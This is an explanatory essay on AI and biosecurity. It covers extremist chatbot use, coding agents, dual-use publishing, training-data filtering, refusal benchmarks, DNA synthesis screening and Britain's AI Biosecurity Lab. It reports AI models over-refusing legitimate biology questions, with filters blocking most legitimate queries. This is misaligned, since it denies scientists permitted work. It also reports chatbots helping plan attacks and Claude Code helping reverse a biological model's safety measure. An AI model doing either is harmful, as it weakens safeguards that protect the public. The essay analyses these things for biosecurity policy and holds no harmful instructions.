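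Organised groups have found other uses for models. CTC Sentinel (2026), a counterterrorism journal, lists propaganda first among the ways extremists might use generative AI, followed by recruitment and radicalisation. Breaking Defense also considers propaganda the most common use so far, but cites reports that members of ISIS and Boko Haram have consulted AI about explosives. *US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks* (Meyer, 2026) reports that four leading chatbots helped federal investigators posing as ordinary users to plan conventional attacks.

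These cases support the sceptics' expectation that violent people mostly choose familiar weapons. They also show that some violent people ask chatbots for advice, and don't always disguise what they are asking. But conventional violence is so much more common than biological terrorism that we would expect most cases to involve familiar weapons even if models greatly helped the rare person who wanted a biological one.

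### Coding agents and specialist software

Biosecurity researchers used to divide the risks from AI between two kinds of tool. Language models would "raise the floor" by giving novices access to existing knowledge, while specialist biological models, which predict or design proteins and genetic sequences, would "raise the ceiling" by helping experts create something more dangerous. This division relied on novices being unable to use the specialist software.

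*Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, a 2026 GovAI post by Righetti, Lukosiute and Black, argues that this assumption is failing. A coding agent is a language model that can write programs, run them and correct its own mistakes over many steps. It can operate a biological model for someone who doesn't know how, and let an expert test many more designs than before. It can also help people alter such a model, including its safeguards, or build a new one.

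Lukosiute, an AI engineer with no experience in biology, spent a weekend using Claude Code to alter a public biological model. She partly reversed a safety measure its developers had built in, and Claude Code never refused. A biology expert had previously needed several weeks for similar work. Righetti and colleagues judge that the altered model adds little risk because better public tools already exist.

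The comparison with the expert is weak, as they acknowledge. Lukosiute could use published code that the expert didn't have, and there was no control group. The altered model improved clearly on the data it had trained on, but its improvement on new data was not statistically significant (p = 0.10). Lukosiute was also a skilled programmer and a novice only in biology, so the case is better evidence that an agent can replace biological expertise for such a person than that it can replace both skills for someone who has neither.

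Coding agents complicate the dispute between those who fear novices and those who fear experts. Novices are usually defined by how little biology they have studied, but a programmer with a coding agent might now be able to use tools that once required a computational biologist. Many of these tools are easy to get. Chan and colleagues cite an analysis of 57 leading biological AI tools in which 61.5% of those classed as potentially dangerous were fully open-source.

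Data may be a more lasting obstacle than programming. Righetti and colleagues estimate that AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, cost about $1 million to train in 2021 and might cost as little as $50,000 with 2026 hardware. The protein structures it was trained on took decades of scientific work and cost about $12 billion. If a harmful ability requires data that nobody has collected, a better coding agent won't supply it. An agent might, however, be able to gather public data scattered across many papers, which is a form of literature synthesis.

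A programmer would also have to judge whether the software's output was any good, and then make it in a laboratory. Trained biologists are better able to do both, so they may gain more from coding agents than the programmers who can now use the tools.

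## Should dangerous literature be kept from journals, models or users?

Novices and trained scientists who misuse a model both rely on published research. Journals could decline to publish the most dangerous papers, developers could leave them out of a model's training data, or models could refuse to explain them. But journals can't withhold papers already in print, a model with a search tool can read what its developer left out, and refusals also block many legitimate scientists. Partly for these reasons, many biosecurity specialists now put more weight on checking who buys physical materials.

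### The mousepox and bird flu papers

In 2001, the *Journal of Virology* published a paper by Australian scientists about a genetically altered version of mousepox, a virus that infects mice but not people. The scientists worried that someone might misuse their unexpected result, but they published it in full, partly to warn others that such a result was possible. They could have given that warning without including the methods. The case became a standard example in arguments about what journals should print.

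Imperiale and Casadevall (2015), in *A New Synthesis for Dual Use Research of Concern*, trace the phrase "dual use dilemma" to a 2004 report by the US National Research Council. They say people then largely ignored the subject until a dispute over two papers on the transmissibility of H5N1 avian influenza.

Teams in the Netherlands and the United States had submitted those papers to *Science* and *Nature* in 2011. That December, a board that advises the US government on biosecurity recommended publishing the conclusions without the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the work. The board also recommended sharing those details privately with public health officials and influenza researchers who needed them.

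This compromise failed largely because nobody had a system for deciding who should receive the details or for sharing them across borders. In February 2012, participants at a World Health Organization meeting favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. In March, the board examined revised versions and reversed its position, supporting publication of one paper unanimously and of the other by 12 votes to 6. It judged that the revised papers would not immediately enable misuse, and that the details could help countries watch for dangerous changes in wild viruses. Both papers were in print by the end of June.

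The board had to decide after the experiments were over and colleagues, reviewers and editors had already seen the results, so redaction could have limited how far the details spread but could not have made them secret. Imperiale and Casadevall conclude that the "dual use" label never successfully identified which research needs extra scrutiny. They add that by 2015 the debate had largely moved from deliberate misuse to laboratory accidents.

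Governments can avoid a late decision by reviewing research before it begins. The White House issued a new policy on high-risk life science research in July 2026. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) quotes Jay Bhattacharya, the director of the National Institutes of Health, as saying that one of the policy's principles is that some categories of research are "too risky to pursue". Stopping an experiment keeps its result out of a model more reliably than redacting the paper, but society also loses any good the result would have done.

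### When every paper looks harmless

Advance review works best when one project is clearly dangerous. It is much less effective against conclusions that emerge only when someone combines several harmless papers, as Swanson did with fish oil. In a 2026 *Nature* article, Alexander Norman and Dalan Bailey propose that policies on dual-use research should account for new risks from technologies including AI. They also want these policies to acknowledge that genetically modifying viruses benefits society, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI*.

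Reviewers could take account of AI by testing what a new paper adds to a model's answers. They would put the same sensitive questions to a capable model twice, once with the paper and once without, and have specialists compare the answers. This would be an uplift test for a paper instead of a model, and it would catch some combinations of information that a human reviewer would miss.

But the result would depend on the model, and models improve. A paper that added nothing in 2026 might become dangerous in 2030, when a better model could combine it with other work. The test would also penalise whoever published last. If two useful results are harmful only together, the journal that receives the second would have to reject good work because another journal had already published the first.

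Language models also make redaction less dependable, because a model may be able to infer an omitted step from similar work, although a wrong guess would waste an attacker's time. Redaction therefore protects best when nothing similar has been published, which is true of a few new findings but not of the older methods that a novice would probably need first. Journals can no longer withhold the papers that a model would use to help a novice choose among those methods.

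Reviewers of dual-use research have also said little about work done entirely on computers. The US policy of May 2024 discussed such work only briefly, according to *Virologist Opinions*, a study based on interviews with virologists. *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* argues that AI developers, who have no common approach to testing biological models for risk, could learn from the years that scientists and policymakers have spent deciding which experiments are too dangerous. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* examines early reviews of the risks and benefits of such models. Its examples show that a simple ban on models that can be misused would also block useful ones, such as a model that can design antibodies against influenza for use as medicines.

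### Leaving dangerous papers out of training

A developer can also remove dangerous material from a model's training data. The best-known experiment is *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, a group that included researchers from the non-profit EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and used automated filters to remove text related to biological threats from the training data of some of them.

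The filtered models knew much less about the harmless stand-in topics that the researchers used to measure dangerous knowledge, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. They then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on text about biological threats. The models resisted up to 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens (word fragments). At roughly three words to four tokens, that is about 45,000 papers of 5,000 words each. Methods that try to suppress knowledge after training failed more than ten times sooner.

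Filtering dangerous literature out of training data matters most for open-weight models, because fine-tuning can cheaply remove their refusals. If the training data had been filtered, the fine-tuned model would comply with harmful requests but have little information about the subject.

However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied with the question, for example through a search tool. This is a serious weakness for literature synthesis, which capable systems already do mainly by retrieving papers. When OpenAI altered gpt-oss to estimate the worst an attacker could do with it, much of the improvement in biology came from letting it browse the web. Filtering would help more against a person who relies on what the model learned in training, or who doesn't know which papers to look for.

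It is also unclear how well the method would work on the largest models. A model with 6.9 billion parameters is small by current standards. A much stronger one might work out some of the missing knowledge from ordinary biology, which a developer can't remove without ruining the model for biologists. The filter would also miss papers that are dangerous only in combination.

Some developers of biological models have chosen not to train them on virology data, but Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) points out that third parties can still find the data if it remains on the web. The article describes a group of researchers' framework for controlling the data itself. The group is most concerned about datasets that link a virus's genes to traits such as how easily it spreads. Under its system of tiered access, most biological data would stay open, and researchers would have to pass stricter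 checks to use the small part that could do the most harm.

Sharing the redacted bird flu details privately would have required similar checks in 2012. A large dataset may be easier to protect than a paper, because someone can leak a paper's main finding in a sentence, while a person training a model usually needs most of the data. A repository can also record who downloads the data. But even one leaked copy would be as permanent as a leaked model, and controls can't do much about data that scientists have already posted.

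The framework would help mostly by making it harder to build specialist models that help experts design something new. Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University, who helped write it, says it is not a response to off-the-shelf versions of ChatGPT and Claude. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports a warning from researchers at several universities that developers often release specialist models without basic safety assessments. Tiered access would give data owners some influence over those developers, but it would hardly change what a chatbot can tell a novice about published papers.

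### What refusals cost biologists

The third option is to let a model learn the material but limit whom it helps. A chatbot usually receives only a question, and a vaccine designer may ask the same question as an attacker. Even the full conversation may not reveal what someone intends. According to Bettelheim and Owens, Anthropic acknowledged this difficulty in its September 2026 account of misuse.

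Researchers have built several sets of questions to test what models refuse to answer. Mahato describes RefusalBench (Weidener and colleagues, 2026), which groups questions on the same topic at different levels of risk, so it can show whether a model responds to the danger or only to the topic. BioSecBench-Refusal (Wintermute and colleagues, 2026) is one of several related sets that test whether a model stays useful on safe questions or gives different users different access. Mahato keeps the results from these sets separate because their makers disagreed about what a model should refuse. Two developers could both report a low rate of mistaken refusals while counting different refusals as mistaken.

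Restricting what models tell users can lead them to refuse many legitimate questions. On a set of legitimate biology questions called Bio Over-Refusal, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 32.0%, about the same share as Claude Opus 4.8, while two models from other companies refused none. Judging by its name, the set's questions are more likely to provoke refusals than those an average biologist asks, so these figures probably overstate how often scientists are refused in daily work. But the difference between models shows that refusing a third of such questions is a developer's choice rather than an unavoidable result of the subject.

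Adding a separate filter can make things worse for legitimate users. Mahato tested one that checked only the model's answers, and it intervened on 97.7% of the legitimate questions. Another, which combined several kinds of information, intervened on 72.0%, and on matched questions it stopped the harmless ones more often than the risky ones. Mahato built these filters for the experiment, so they don't represent the ones companies use, but they show how easily a filter can react to biology in general.

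Even a much better filter would mostly block honest people, because so few users intend harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people ask a million biology questions and ten of them come from someone planning an attack. A filter that blocks nine of those ten and 5% of the rest would block about 50,000 legitimate questions.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 launched with filters that blocked many ordinary biology questions. An update in August 2026 cut these false blocks by about 85%, according to Hindustan Times. The same cut in the example would reduce the number of blocked legitimate questions to about 7,500, but the filter would still block more than 800 legitimate questions for every malicious one.

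Blocking 7,500 questions could still be worthwhile if the nine malicious ones would otherwise have led to a catastrophe, but most of them would not have. Someone who is refused can also turn to another model, a textbook or a colleague. Honest scientists can do the same, so part of the harm to them is only lost time. The virologists' interviewers warn that badly designed measures could limit the benefits of AI without meaningfully reducing biological risk. Refusing to give information that any search engine will provide comes closest to this.

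Developers can avoid some of the trade-off by checking the person instead of the question. In September 2026, Anthropic began giving more access to vetted life science professionals. OpenAI sponsors vetted developers of pandemic preparedness tools and extends access to government partners. Anthropic argues that safe access to advanced biological help will "necessarily require account and institutional signals" that a user is legitimate, and enough stored data to identify misuse.

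Vetting is a better guide to intent than the wording of a question, but it has drawbacks. A scientist at a well-known university can prove who they are more easily than one at a small company or in a poorer country. Companies must also keep records of unpublished research, which some laboratories will not want to share. And vetting can't identify an insider who has a real job but plans to cause harm. It works best against unqualified strangers, the group that most uplift trials have studied.

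### What uplift studies leave out

The same conflict affects the studies that measure uplift. A full report of a planning trial would contain the best plans, the experts' explanations of why the others failed, and the model's most useful answers. An attacker could learn more from such a report than from the model, because specialists would have separated the good advice from the bad.

Researchers therefore withhold a good deal. The organisers of the 2023 hackathon kept their checklist private, and SecureBio does the same with the answers to its main tests. OpenAI used unrelated agents in its planning trial, which protected the public without hiding anything from readers but made the trial less realistic.

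Redaction makes outside scrutiny harder. Outsiders can't judge whether a secret grading scheme rewarded workable plans or merely detailed ones, or find the flawed questions in a secret set. Rodriguez and colleagues, for example, needed the chat logs and notebooks from the 2025 laboratory trial to find that wrong choices of materials or method caused many of the failures, which nobody could have discovered from the published success rates.

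Company reports often omit details that would not help anyone make a weapon, such as how many people took part, how long they had, what each group scored on average and whether the model's safeguards were on. Journals and governments could reasonably require these details while letting authors withhold the name of an agent, the steps of a plan and the text of a model's answers.

For the rest, a small group of outsiders could see the full study under a duty of confidentiality, much as the STREAM reporting standard already allows for hazardous details. OpenAI similarly offers vetted applicants a $50,000 bounty for breaking its biological safeguards. Such arrangements are much better than no scrutiny, provided that the developer doesn't choose all the reviewers and that the reviewers can publish their disagreements. Readers would still have to trust the reviewers because they couldn't check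 the evidence themselves.

A study that ranks models by how much they help, or how rarely they refuse, can also help malicious actors, even if it reveals no biology. The ranking is useful to regulators and to companies choosing a research assistant, but an attacker can also use it to decide which model to try. Withholding the models' names would protect little, since anyone can test several models in an afternoon, and it would remove the pressure on developers whose models do badly.

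### Checking orders for synthetic DNA

An attacker who has read every relevant paper still needs materials. Companies make DNA to order from a sequence the customer supplies, and laboratories can also buy benchtop machines to make it themselves. To screen an order, the supplier compares it with a list of "sequences of concern", which are linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins, and checks that the customer is legitimate.

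The protection from screening DNA orders doesn't depend on what the customer knows. If screening stopped nine in ten attackers who needed synthetic DNA, their chance of success would fall to a tenth of what it was. If a model then tripled their chance of producing a sound plan, they would still be less than a third as likely to succeed as they were before screening. Screening also hinders honest scientists much less than model refusals do, because most orders have nothing to do with dangerous organisms.

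Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*, describe US practice as a series of reactions to events, beginning in 2002, when scientists made poliovirus chemically. Companies developed screening software in the mid-2000s and formed a consortium in 2009 to run voluntary checks. According to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, the US government made federal life science funding conditional on buying from suppliers who followed the framework's rules. An executive order in May 2025 required agencies to revise or replace the framework.

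The replacement came on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* reports that anyone who receives federal life science funding must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop machines from certified suppliers. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will write the standards, maintain the list of sequences and red-team suppliers and their software. Under the 2024 framework, suppliers mostly attested to their own compliance.

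| Part of the policy | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Orders | Suppliers screen them with software that NIST has verified |
| Customers | Suppliers verify who they are and keep records for at least eight years |
| Suspicious orders | The screening service reports flagged orders to federal authorities such as the FBI |
| Benchtop machines | New machines refuse jobs that a verified screener has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use |
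| Penalties | Violators can lose their funding at once and be ineligible for up to five years |

One researcher's violation can count against a whole institution, so universities have a strong reason to enforce the rules. The policy will apply in full from October 2027.

The policy covers only people and organisations that take federal research money, which is its main gap. Private laboratories, companies and individuals can still buy from suppliers who don't screen, and NTI observes that suppliers with only private customers have little reason to bear the cost of screening. A malicious actor is unlikely to hold a federal grant, so the policy's effect on attackers will depend largely on whether suppliers apply the same checks to everybody. According to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese-language account of a report in *Science*, Kevin Esvelt hopes they will, and he also considers some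 of the policy's key terms vague.

Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins is concerned that scientists can alter organisms in many ways without ordering synthetic DNA. She regards screening as necessary but wants more money for vaccines and hospitals, which would help in any outbreak, natural or deliberate. Drew Endy of Stanford University calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubts that NIST will have enough money to do its work in the short time it has.

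Congress could close the gap in coverage. A bill that Senator Tom Cotton introduced in January 2026 would direct the Secretary of Commerce to make gene synthesis providers screen orders and customers, according to National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). NTI wants Congress to combine it with a similar House bill and cover every supplier that sells to US or foreign customers. In June, scientists and AI developers published an *open letter in support of mandatory nucleic acid synthesis screening and recordkeeping*. Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who run competing AI companies, were among those who signed. They have an interest in a rule that puts the duty on DNA suppliers instead of AI companies, but many life scientists also signed, and major US synthesis companies have endorsed legislation covering the whole market.

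US law can't bind foreign suppliers that sell only abroad. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that access to the American market could persuade many of them to screen anyway, and describes parallel efforts in the United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand. Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) has issued *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers*.

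Screening also involves some secrecy. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out goals for 2030 on behalf of Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder. It wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% to identify sequences of concern in realistic tests. It also wants "strategic ambiguity", meaning that an attacker can't easily find out which suppliers might let an order through.

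Publishing each supplier's screening test results would help honest customers and embarrass careless suppliers, but it would also show attackers which suppliers to choose. If 80% of suppliers screened orders and 90% of those caught a dangerous one, an attacker who picked a supplier at random would fail 72% of the time. An attacker who knew the results might never fail. The need for secrecy shrinks as coverage approaches 100%, which is another reason to make screening universal. The same is not true of secrecy over published papers, because one accessible copy is enough to defeat it.

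### Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab

In late 2026, the United Kingdom set up an AI Biosecurity Lab, which Hindustan Times describes as the first of its kind. It will use AI to speed up research on diseases, medicines and vaccines, and work to ensure that AI doesn't help anyone build a biological weapon. The government is providing £100 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million. Google DeepMind will collaborate on research and plans to offer trusted access to its leading models.

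The Lab's work on vaccines would be useful even if secrecy fails, since a vaccine protects people however an attacker learned to make the pathogen. But vaccines arrive slowly, so this work can't replace checks on materials or users.

Companies could supply up to two-thirds of the combined £300 million, and the Lab may have to report that those companies' models are dangerous. The Lab would be more credible if the government, not the companies, decided which results it published. With that independence, the Lab could also examine the chat logs and plans that uplift studies can't safely include.
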